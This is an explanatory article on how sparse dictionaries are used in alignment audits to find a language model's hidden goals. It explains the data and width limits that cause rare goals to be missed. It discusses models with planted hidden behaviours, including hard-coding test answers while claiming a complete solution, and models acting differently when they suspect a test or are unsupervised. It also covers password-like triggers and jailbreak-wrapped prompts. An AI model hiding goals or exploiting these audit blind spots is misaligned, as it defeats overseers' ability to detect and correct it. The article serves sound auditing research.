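# What Sparse Dictionaries Miss When They Are Used to Find a Model's Goals

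## What a sparse dictionary is and how it is used to look for a model's goals

A large language model is a neural network that a developer trains on text, then on examples and ratings of good answers. Training shapes what the model does in the cases it covers but doesn't settle what the model will do in others. The model can end up with a goal that nobody intended, meaning a lasting tendency towards some outcome, such as winning the user's approval or favouring one country's interests. An alignment audit is a search for such goals, and for hidden or unintended behaviour more broadly. Auditors question the model and watch its answers, and they can also examine the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. A common tool for this is the sparse dictionary, a learned list of thousands or millions of directions into which those numbers break down. People can name many of these directions,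 such as "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific papers", so an auditor who doesn't know what goals a model has can read the list for clues. How well this works depends on a series of steps, and a goal can be missed at any of them.

### Why auditors look inside

Many goals can fit the same behaviour. A model that agrees with its users more often than the facts allow may want their approval, may want high marks from whoever grades its answers, or may have learned a rule that disagreement is rude. On most transcripts, all three produce the same words. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopping trip. If we know only that someone spent ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two dollars each, we can rule out six oranges, but we can't tell whether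 they bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, or some other combination that adds up to ten dollars.

It is also hard to think of the right hypothesis. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and set another language model to work out which. One behaviour was to become drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The investigating model had transcript summaries that directly described the rising enthusiasm, but it wrongly identified the behaviour as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against evidence is easy, while generating the right one from a large space of possibilities is hard. A test compares hypotheses in the candidate set, meaning those an auditor has and can test, and rarely adds a new one.

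The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued for a general version of this worry, called the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often support a theory by showing that it beats the rivals they know of, but this helps only if the true theory is among those compared. The evidence people had when Aristotle's mechanics was dominant also supported the later mechanics of Descartes and Newton, which nobody had yet thought of. Stanford holds that scientists in virtually every field have repeatedly been in that position, so they are probably in it now. John Stuart Mill had already suspected that there are rival hypotheses which, "for want of anything analogous in our experience, our minds are unfitted to conceive". Critics have replied that science as a body would still find alternatives that individual scientists may miss. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff,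 2011) examines two answers to that reply and finds both lacking. Even if the reply holds for the history of physics, it offers little reassurance to an auditor, who usually works in a small team on one model with limited time.

Bottom-up search tries to avoid being limited by the auditor's imagination by listing what is in the model first and forming hypotheses from the list. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that sparse dictionaries have an edge here. Unlike methods such as logistic regression, a dictionary does not need someone to supply the concept. Dictionaries have a poor record on concepts named in advance. Peng and colleagues cite two evaluations, one on 113 classification tasks and one on 500 concepts, in which simpler methods such as logistic regression on the raw activations did as well or better. They suspect this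 is because the dictionary's copy of the activations holds less information than the activations themselves.

They add that a dictionary's unreliability does less harm in this use, because a later check of whether the concept really predicts the behaviour will catch a bad candidate. That seems right, but the check can't catch a goal that was never among the candidates, and in an audit, missing a goal is likely to be the more serious error.

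### Activation vectors, features and superposition

A language model passes each token of text, which is a word or piece of a word, through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model, the list has 4,096 entries.

The obvious thing to try is to ask what each entry, or neuron, stands for. This mostly fails, because a neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual theory is that the units lie elsewhere. A feature, meaning a property that the model itself represents, is on this view a direction in the space of activation vectors, and it need not line up with any neuron. An activation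 vector $x$ is then a sum of the directions $f_i$ of whatever features are present, each scaled by its strength $a_i$:

$$x = \sum_{i} a_i f_i$$

Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, so any additional directions must overlap with others, and a reading along one direction will pick up some of the others. This is called interference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it by storing red, green and blue in two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart. If only red is present, at strength 1, the red reading is 1 and the other two are −½ each. The function $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ replaces negative readings with zero, which makes all three readings exact. If red and green are both present at strength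 1, their readings are ½ each and the blue reading is −1, so ReLU still gives the right colours, but at half their strength.

The scheme therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small ReLU networks learn such arrangements, including triangles, though they thought it very unclear what carries over to real networks. The layer size needed also depends on how the features are read. According to Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a layer whose size is nearly the square of the number active at once. Methods that exploit sparsity can use a layer whose size is proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor. So if superposition is right, the way to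 take an activation vector apart is to look for the few directions that together account for it.

Some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes, and a method that looks for single directions can at best find pieces of them.

### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows the feature directions of a trained model in advance, so researchers estimate them from its activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to copy activation vectors by way of a long list of mostly zeros:

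$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, z + b_d$$

The encoder, on the left, turns $x$ into the list $z$. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the number of entries is the dictionary's width, which is normally many times the length of $x$. The decoder, on the right, gives each latent its own direction $d_i$ (a column of $W_d$), multiplies the direction by the latent's value, and adds everything up into the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$. The $b$ terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these numbers to lower a loss over a very large number of activation vectors:

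$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The squared error is low when the copy is close to the original. The sparsity penalty grows with latent activity and so pushes most latents to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without a penalty, an SAE could rebuild its input without separating anything meaningful. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each token.

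Bricken and colleagues trained sparse dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Dictionaries for large commercial models now have millions of latents.

The loss does not depend on what the language model does next. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a direction's effect on the model's output can then serve as an independent check on that direction. For an auditor it is also a disadvantage, because training gives no extra weight to a direction that takes up little of the activation vector but has a large effect on behaviour.

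### A dictionary with three latents

A small example shows how the usual measurements work. The activation vectors have two entries, and the dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, with an offset of −1 on the second latent and none on the others. The example uses four tokens.

| Token | Activation vector | Latents | Rebuilt vector | Squared error |
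|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 0 | (5, 0) | 0 |
| B | (3, 4) | 3, 3, 0 | (3, 3) | 1 |
| C | (−3, −4) | 0, 0, 5 | (−3, −4) | 0 |
| D | (−5, 0) | 0, 0, 3 | (−1.8, −2.4) | 16 |

The width is 3. L0, the average number of latents active on one token, is (1 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.25. The part of an activation vector that the dictionary fails to rebuild is its reconstruction error, and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is that error's share of the variance of the activations:

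$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

Here the mean vector $\bar{x}$ is zero and every activation vector has squared length 25, so the FVU is 17/100 = 0.17. Many papers instead report explained variance, which is 1 − 0.17 = 0.83.

Nearly all of the error comes from token D, because no latent points in D's direction. The third latent is still active on D because its direction partly overlaps with D's, so someone who looked only at the latents would mistake D for a weaker instance of C.

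In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of realistic scale, with a width of 73,728 and L0 between 80 and 320, for the open model Gemma-2-2B.

### The search, step by step

Two published searches used dictionaries in different ways. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wanted to explain why GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, becomes broadly malicious after further training ("fine-tuning") on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigating model a dictionary as one tool for finding the planted behaviours.

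1. Choose a layer and a body of text. Wang and colleagues took the middle layer and a sample of the text on which GPT-4o had first trained, on the hypothesis that the representations that matter for generalisation form at that stage.
2. Train a dictionary on the activations, or borrow one. Wang and colleagues trained their own, with 2.1 million latents. Sheshadri and colleagues borrowed one that the company Goodfire had released for Llama 3.3 70B, the model they started from, so it predates the planted behaviours. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also relies on released dictionaries, for open models such as Gemma 2 9B.
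3. Run prompts through the model and record the latents. For Wang and colleagues these were prompts that bring out the misbehaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used 50 generic investigation prompts.
4. Rank the latents. Wang and colleagues computed each latent's average activation before and after fine-tuning, sorted by the increase, and kept 1,000, or about one in 2,000. Sheshadri and colleagues made no such comparison. They kept the 50 strongest latents at each token and had a language model throw out the tokens where those latents shared no theme.
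5. Label the latents that come out on top. A person or a language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and writes down what they have in common. One can also list the output words that lie closest to the latent's direction. To score a label, a language model marks the texts that fit it, and the researcher checks whether the latent is active on those. Shi and colleagues caution that a feature which people can describe well need not be one the network uses.
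6. Form a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues' strongest latent is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. They named it the "toxic persona" and proposed that the model had learned such characters in its first training and that the bad examples then amplified them. Nothing in the dictionary makes this jump from a label to an account of the model; a reader has to make it.
7. Test the hypothesis by steering and by watching behaviour. Steering adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation vector at every token, $x \rightarrow x + \alpha d_i$. If adding it brings the behaviour out in the ordinary model and subtracting it suppresses the behaviour in the suspect one, the latent probably has a causal part in it. Strong steering can make a model incoherent, so Wang and colleagues limited the strength to what left at most 10% of answers incoherent.

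Steering and interpretation can come in either order. Wang and colleagues steered first, which cut the 1,000 latents to 10, and then interpreted those 10 closely.

The researchers knew which misbehaviour they were explaining, so they could use prompts that elicited it and a grader that scored the steered answers for it. An auditor who doesn't know what misbehaviour to look for can't do this. When the researchers repeated the ranking with only the fine-tuning data, the toxic-persona latent and three sarcastic-persona latents were still among the top 100. But they write that they do not know how well the causal test would work without a known behaviour to measure, and they leave the discovery of unforeseen misbehaviour to future research. The ranking also needs a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, and a goal that was equally active in both copies would not rank highly.

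### Variance, concepts and goals

A claim that a dictionary covers most of a layer could refer to variance, concepts or goals. Coverage of variance is one minus the FVU. Coverage of concepts is the share of the model's features for which the dictionary has a matching latent. Coverage of goals, also called recall, is the share of the model's goals that a search with the dictionary brings to the auditor's attention. On a real model, only coverage of variance is easy to compute, because nobody has a complete list of the model's features, let alone its goals. That is probably why people quote the variance figure.

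Reconstruction can be nearly perfect even when the dictionary contains nothing about the goal. Suppose every activation vector in the miniature example has a third entry, which is 5 when the conversation reaches a territorial dispute in which the model secretly favours one side, and 0 otherwise. This happens on one token in 10,000, and the remaining tokens are A, B, C and D in equal parts. The three latents have no component along the new entry, so they miss the goal completely, and the FVU is 0.1701. Adding a fourth latent that captures the goal perfectly lowers the FVU only to 0.1700. An auditor would see no difference between those two numbers, yet no ranking or labelling of the original three latents could reveal the goal. A dictionary that reconstructed only A to D, without any error, would explain 99.99% of the variance and still contain nothing about the dispute.

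Korznikov and colleagues compared how much variance SAEs explain with how many true features they recover, using artificial data whose features were known. They built 100-dimensional activation vectors from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were active on one vector in 16 and others on fewer than one in 300,000, to imitate the long tail of feature frequencies in real models. They then trained four kinds of SAE, with the width and L0 set to the true values. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost exclusively the most frequent ones.

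Real features are not random directions, so the percentages may not carry over. The bias towards frequent features is more likely to carry over, because it comes from a loss that adds up squared error over tokens. In a version of the test where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK, another kind of sparse dictionary, closely matched only 3 of 3,200. BatchTopK's failure there came from the training method rather than the data.

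Ordinary SAEs also do little or no better than partly random ones on other common scores. On real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns were tied to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 on how well labels fit the latents, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 on targeted edits to the model, against 0.72.

Finding a concept in a model is not enough to identify a goal. A latent for a country does not show that a model favours that country, since any model trained on news will represent it. To identify the goal, an auditor has to notice that the concept may affect the model's choices, and then test how. One behaviour that Sheshadri and colleagues planted was hard-coding the answers to test cases in impossible programming problems and presenting the result as a complete solution. Their dictionary found a closely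 related latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigating model responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding and did not probe for hard-coded tests.

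## Choosing the text the dictionary is trained on

A feature that the chosen text never activates can't appear in the dictionary, however wide the dictionary is. The loss counts errors only on the activation vectors that the model produces on that text, so pointing a latent in the direction of such a feature doesn't lower the loss.

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, give a formula for this risk. If a feature is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and tokens were independent draws, the chance that a sample of $U$ tokens doesn't contain it at all is

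$$(1-p)^U$$

Training on the same sample again gives the dictionary more examples of the features in it but can't add a feature that is missing. This matters because stored activations can take up several terabytes, and Koriagin and colleagues recommend storing fewer and replaying them. They trained dictionaries on Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, and found that explained variance stopped rising beyond a certain sample size. For 32,000 latents, that size was about 40 million tokens, even when training processed 1.28 billion in total. They advise storing the smallest sample that comes within 0.005 of the best explained variance.

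That is sensible if the aim is reconstruction, but an auditor should be wary of it. The secret preference in the territorial-dispute example changed the FVU by about 0.0001, a fiftieth of that tolerance. If a feature is active on one token in 40 million, a stored sample of 40 million tokens has a 37% chance of missing it, whereas 1.28 billion fresh tokens would contain it about 32 times. Tokens also aren't independent, as Koriagin and colleagues point out. If the feature is active only in one kind of conversation, for 100 tokens each time, such a conversation occurs once in 4 billion tokens, and even the 1.28 billion fresh tokens would have a 73% chance of missing it.

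Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, also found that dictionaries can reconstruct activations about equally well without learning the same features. Dictionaries trained on much less data often came close to the reconstruction quality of a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. But for one kind of dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to only 29% at 50 million.

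### Goals that web text may not activate

Most dictionaries are trained on web pages and similar documents, as language models are at first. Some goals depend on situations that such text rarely contains. In a chat, special markers separate the user's turns from the model's, and the model plays the part of an assistant. In long agentic work, the model may be fifty tool calls into a task, with its own earlier notes in its context. A feature that is active only in these situations will have a $p$ close to zero on web text.

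If a model behaves differently when it classifies its situation as a test, then audit transcripts and logs from ordinary use will activate different features. A goal that the model pursues only when nobody seems to be checking could be missing from all of the auditor's transcripts. A dictionary can learn the goal without the model acting on it, though, because a model that recognises an opportunity to pursue the goal but doesn't take it may still represent the opportunity.

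A dictionary may be able to capture many goals without being trained on special text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found its "toxic persona" latent in a dictionary trained on the activations of the base model (the model before its training as an assistant) over 136 billion tokens of ordinary documents that included no chats. If fine-tuning builds a goal out of concepts the model already had, a dictionary like this will probably contain some trace of it. A goal tied to being an assistant or an agent is more likely to be missing.

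### Web text against chat text

Refusal is a convenient test of this because researchers can compute its direction independently of the dictionary. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) computed it for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model, as the average difference between the model's activation vectors on 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They then trained two dictionaries for the model, each with 32,768 latents, using 400 million tokens for each. For one, they used the Pile, a large collection of web text and other documents, wrapped in the model's chat format. For the other, they used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with various chatbots.

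On chat text, the Pile dictionary explained 75% of the variance and the chat dictionary 81%, but they differed much more in how well they captured refusal. The Pile dictionary needed more than 32 latents to approximate the refusal direction better than one latent from the chat dictionary did. The chat dictionary's top latents were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, while one of the Pile dictionary's top three was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile dictionary had a latent for talk of harm in general, active on words such as "bomb", but an auditor reading its list of latents would have struggled to see that the model has a habit of refusing.

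Kissane and colleagues trained only one dictionary on each text, so chance could have affected their results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries with 131,000 latents on the same part of Llama 3 8B and the same text, changing only the random starting values. The dictionaries in each pair shared just 30% of their features. But chance probably doesn't explain the refusal result, because Kissane and colleagues got it in several variants. A dictionary trained on 100 million tokens of users' instructions alone also captured the refusal direction better than the Pile dictionary. So did a dictionary trained on chat text with the *base* model's activations. For this feature, the choice of text mattered more than which version of the model the activations came from.

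In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the same weakness in their own dictionaries. They had trained the ones released for the chat version of Gemma 2 on pretraining text in chat format, with no replies from the model. As a test, they tried to use the activations of Gemma 2 9B to identify prompts with harmful intent. The training set for this task had 4,046 prompts, some wrapped in jailbreaks (text meant to get a model to comply with requests it would refuse). The test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, some with jailbreaks absent from the training set.

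A linear probe, which learns one direction from labelled examples, served as the comparison. It scored 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, so the information was clearly in the activations. The best single latent of the original dictionary did much worse.

Smith and colleagues then trained some dictionaries from scratch on chats and fine-tuned others from existing dictionaries. For the fine-tuned ones, they varied the starting dictionary and how far along in its training it was, and in some runs they reset a share of the latents at random so that these could learn something new. Every version improved on the original as long as the text included the model's own replies, and none was systematically better than the rest. They therefore recommend the method that takes the least compute, which is to take a dictionary trained on pretraining text and fine-tune it on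 a small amount of chat data.

The improvement closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the rebuilt activation vectors. On the new prompts, these probes scored below a probe trained on the real activations, by 0.048 when the original dictionary rebuilt the vectors and by 0.039 when a fine-tuned one did. Chat text therefore recovered about a fifth of the score lost with the original dictionary on this task. Smith and colleagues can't tell whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent or the dictionaries fail to learn it. Either way, an auditor shouldn't assume that training on the right kind of text is enough for a concept to show up as a latent.

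### What current dictionaries train on

Google DeepMind followed its own advice for the next release. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each with a version for the chat model. The team made the chat versions by fine-tuning the pretraining dictionaries on Gemma's own replies to user prompts from OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M. This is an improvement for auditing chatbots, but both collections consist of ordinary chat, so a feature that becomes active only deep into a task with tools would still be rare or missing.

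Others still rely on pretraining text. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) trains dictionaries on pretraining data for all layers of seven Qwen models, six of which are base models. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) studies step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3 models, but its dictionaries were trained on a sample of the pretraining corpus of SmolLM2, an unrelated small model, rather than on reasoning transcripts. This can work if the features that trigger reasoning are also active on ordinary documents, but it can't reveal a feature that appears only in the middle of a long chain of reasoning.

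One current approach to studying agents is to use a dictionary trained on another model. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran transcripts of agents in training through a separate language model with a dictionary of 262,000 latents. It kept only the latents that were active on the agents' own output and looked for those whose activity changed over training, as possible signs of changes in behaviour. The latents serve as tags on the text. They can show that the agents started to write differently, but they can't show anything the agents represented and left out of their output, because the activations come from the other model.

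### Whether latents describe the model or the text

Even when the activations come from the right model, many latents may mostly describe the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained dictionaries on the trained models and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing or almost nothing. Some copies had the weights from the start of training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one version of these kept the trained word representations at its input and output. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector for every token.

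They sampled 100 latents from each dictionary, had a language model write a label for each, and then had a model judge from the label whether marked tokens in a passage were the right ones. For the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction was often similar too. The smaller models showed a clearer gap. (Korznikov and colleagues did something different: they made the *dictionary* partly random and left the language model alone.)

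A possible explanation is that language is already sparse, since any given word or topic appears rarely, and a random network preserves much of that structure. Heap and colleagues showed with toy data that this can happen, but they leave open whether it is the main cause in language models. They did find that latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while most latents in the random copies responded to only one or a few. They claim only that the average label score doesn't show dictionaries learning anything extra from trained models, not that the dictionaries learn nothing extra.

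A latent may reflect only what was in the text, which gives an auditor a further reason not to read a goal into its label. Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones was active on question marks. It separated them because only the harmless set contained questions, a flaw in the data that they then fixed. They conclude that the dictionaries were as useful for investigating datasets as for investigating models.

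Heap and colleagues recommend training a comparison dictionary on a randomised copy of the model as a routine check. For an audit, a copy from before the suspect training is a more informative comparison. Ranking latents by their increase also uses such a copy.

### What each choice costs and leaves out

An auditor can also have the model write the training text. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave models only the marker that begins a text and let them continue. They reasoned that web text may contain things outside what the model has learned, and that these could produce latents that don't reflect the model. To measure this, they counted latents that were often active on random strings of tokens. In five of the seven models they tested, dictionaries trained on the model's own text had fewer of these latents than dictionaries trained on web text.

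But Cho and colleagues also compared dictionaries that differed only in their random starting values. Across five models, dictionaries trained on the Pile shared more features with each other than dictionaries trained on the model's own text did. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares of matching features were 11% and 9%. Cho and colleagues think that web text is diverse enough to cover what these models know. Text that a model writes with no prompt is also of limited use for an audit, because it contains no user to please and no task to cheat on.

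At least for small models, collecting the right text is often a bigger obstacle than the computing time needed to train the dictionary. In *Less is Enough* (2026), a dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took about 4.4 hours to train on four Nvidia H100 chips.

| Text | Main cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and other pretraining text | Low, and released dictionaries exist for many open models | Most of the assistant role, long tool use, and features that only later training created |
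| Logs of real use | Access and users' privacy; outside auditors may have to make do with public chat collections | Situations that haven't come up yet |
| Text the model writes unprompted | Computing time to generate it | Replies to users, and actions with tools |
| The model's replies and agent transcripts on chosen prompts | Computing time, plus working environments for the agents | Whatever the prompts don't bring up, and goals the model pursues only when it doesn't suspect a test |
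| Text written around a suspected goal | Low, since a small amount can go into a larger mix | Goals that nobody suspected |

Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to train a dictionary on text written about a suspected goal. Kissane and colleagues cite a 2024 claim by Bricken and colleagues that adding synthetic text about bioweapons to a dictionary's training data made it learn more features about bioweapons. However, Smith and colleagues added the prompts from their harmful-intent test to the fine-tuning mix, repeated various numbers of times, and saw no significant difference in how well the latents detected harmful intent. A dictionary may learn more latents about a subject without learning the one an auditor needs.

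Training text that is too narrow may also be a problem. In the discussion under *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a reader asked what would happen if a dictionary were trained only on examples of refusal. The reply was a guess that the dictionary would use its spare latents for narrow combinations of the few concepts in the text, a form of feature splitting (one feature breaking into several narrower latents). Nobody in the exchange had tried it.

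### Can text reveal a goal nobody thought of?

An auditor who picks text to activate a particular goal already has that goal in mind, which defeats the purpose of a bottom-up search. The dictionary may still help confirm the goal or show how the model represents it, but it adds no new goals to the list of candidates.

The problem is less severe than it sounds, because the text has to contain the right situation but the auditor doesn't have to know what the model wants in it. Someone who includes conversations about international politics because users have them can find a bias towards one country without having suspected it. The text doesn't need labels either. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks, replying to the DeepMind study, gave an example where labels would be hard to get. A model might tell people what they believe to be the correct answer, or what the model itself believes to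 be correct, and when the two agree the output is the same. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in such cases, where no available data isolates the thought process that worries the auditor, and only about 35% in finding problems that nobody anticipated. Another participant doubted that such data would often be unavailable if people put real effort into making it.

A dictionary could in principle separate the two mechanisms without labels. But if both are active on every token of the training text, the sparsity penalty favours one latent for both, so the text has to include cases where only one is active. Writing such cases on purpose would again require someone to have thought of the distinction. A broad sample might include them by accident.

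Suppose a goal is active on one token in 10,000 in conversations about territorial disputes, and these conversations make up a thousandth of a broad sample. In 400 million tokens, the amount Kissane and colleagues used, the goal is active on about 40 tokens, perhaps all from a few conversations. If the auditor raises the share of these conversations to a tenth, the goal is active on about 4,000 tokens. This requires guessing the right situation, and it leaves less room for all the others. A broad sample avoids the need to guess, but it may leave each goal too rare to get its own latent, depending on the dictionary's width.

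One could sample for variety, so that unusual text takes up more of the mix than it does in ordinary use. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with a method that selects for diversity, and found that random sampling was generally better for reconstruction, while the diverse samples often gave better label scores. Randomly initialised models can also get good label scores, so we can't tell from these scores whether the diverse samples brought in more of the model's own features. The comparison is worth repeating on a model with a planted goal, to see which sample produces a latent for that goal.

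Any practical sample of text would miss some goals. If a model acts on a goal only after seeing a particular phrase, like a password, a sample of ordinary text will almost certainly not contain that phrase. The sample will also almost certainly miss a goal that depends on an opportunity the model hasn't had yet, such as unsupervised access to a company's accounts. An auditor can simulate some of these opportunities and add the transcripts to the training text, but this helps only if someone has thought of the opportunity and the model treats the simulation as real.

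## How large a dictionary must be to hold a rare goal

Even when the training text contains a goal, the dictionary may have no latent for it. The number of latents is fixed, and training tends to assign them to the features that reduce the loss most. Representing a goal that is active on very few tokens hardly reduces the loss.

### Why rare features lose

Suppose a feature is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, always at strength $a$, and its direction is at right angles to every other feature's. Without a latent for it, each of those tokens adds $a^2$ to the squared error. With a latent of value $z$, the token costs $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ instead, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. That cost is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, and the saving per token is then $(a - \lambda/2)^2$. Averaged over all tokens, the latent saves

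$$p\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 \approx p\,a^2$$

The approximation holds when $a$ is large compared with $\lambda$. A latent for a feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ saves nothing, so the dictionary doesn't learn one, however common the feature is. A TopK dictionary has no sparsity penalty, so the saving is $p\,a^2$, but only on tokens where the latent is among the $k$ largest.

A dictionary with $N$ latents has the lowest loss if it covers the $N$ features that reduce the loss most. Strength can make up for rarity, since a feature ten times as strong as another can be a hundred times as rare and reduce the loss as much.

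Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model how a dictionary allocates its latents among features. If all features are equally strong and each needs one latent, the best dictionary of width $N$ holds the $N$ most common features. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that features don't overlap, but acknowledge that real dictionaries violate both assumptions.

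To turn this into a cut-off, we need to know how fast frequency falls with rank. A simple guess is that features follow Zipf's law, as words roughly do, so the $r$-th most common feature is active on about 1 token in $r$. A dictionary of width $N$ then holds features down to about 1 token in $N$, and a feature active on 1 token in a million needs about a million latents. If frequency falls more slowly, more features rank above the rare one, and the dictionary has to be wider still.

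### An illustrative goal

Suppose conversations are 1,000 tokens long and a goal is active on 20 tokens in one of every 100,000 conversations, or 1 token in 5 million. The goal is 1,000 times rarer in web text, and an auditor has 8 billion training tokens of either conversations or web text.

| Training text | How often the goal is active | Latents needed | Active tokens in 8 billion | Conversations or documents they come from |
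|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations of this kind | 1 token in 5 million | About 5 million | 1,600 | 80 |
| Web text | 1 token in 5 billion | About 5 billion | 1.6 | 0.08 |

A dictionary with 16 million latents, trained on the conversations, is more than large enough to hold the goal. The 2.1-million-latent dictionary in which OpenAI's researchers found the "toxic persona" would be too small, unless the goal's feature were unusually strong.

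With web text, the same 16 million latents are about 300 times too few, and the feature would have to be about 18 times as strong as a typical one to make up for that. Even then, the dictionary would probably never be trained on an example of it, because the tokens that activate it come 20 at a time, and 8 billion tokens of web text have only about an 8% chance of containing any of them.

### What Anthropic measured on Claude 3 Sonnet

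The cut-off fits the best available measurement, from *Scaling Monosemanticity* by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024). They trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. To test whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, they gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote a label for each latent, and a human rater decided whether any label specifically named the concept as its most important part.

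Claude could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the widest dictionary.

They then took 100 to 200 concepts each from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Concepts with common names almost always had a latent, and concepts with rare names usually didn't. For each dictionary width, the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of a latent was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. When they rescaled frequency by the number of working latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. They conclude that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working latents.

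The curve is a gradual S-shape, so some concepts below the threshold have latents and some above it don't. Counting names also understates how often a feature is active. Many country latents, for example, are also active on descriptions of the country. The dictionary's training text closely resembled Claude's own, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in the dictionary's text or in Claude's matters. An auditor can raise the frequency in the dictionary's text, but this may help less if the concept was rare in the model's own training and so left only a weak feature.

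The rater's judgement is also limited, because a label describes only the passages where a latent is strongest. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent is unrelated to the bridge.

A combination of latents may represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. An auditor could in principle identify a goal from such a combination, but would have to know which latents to combine.

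### Latents that never become active

The relevant size is the number of working latents, which can be much smaller than the width. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it wasn't active on any of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Going from the middle dictionary, with 4 million latents, to the largest, with 34 million, multiplied the width by about eight but the number of working latents by only about four, to 12 million.

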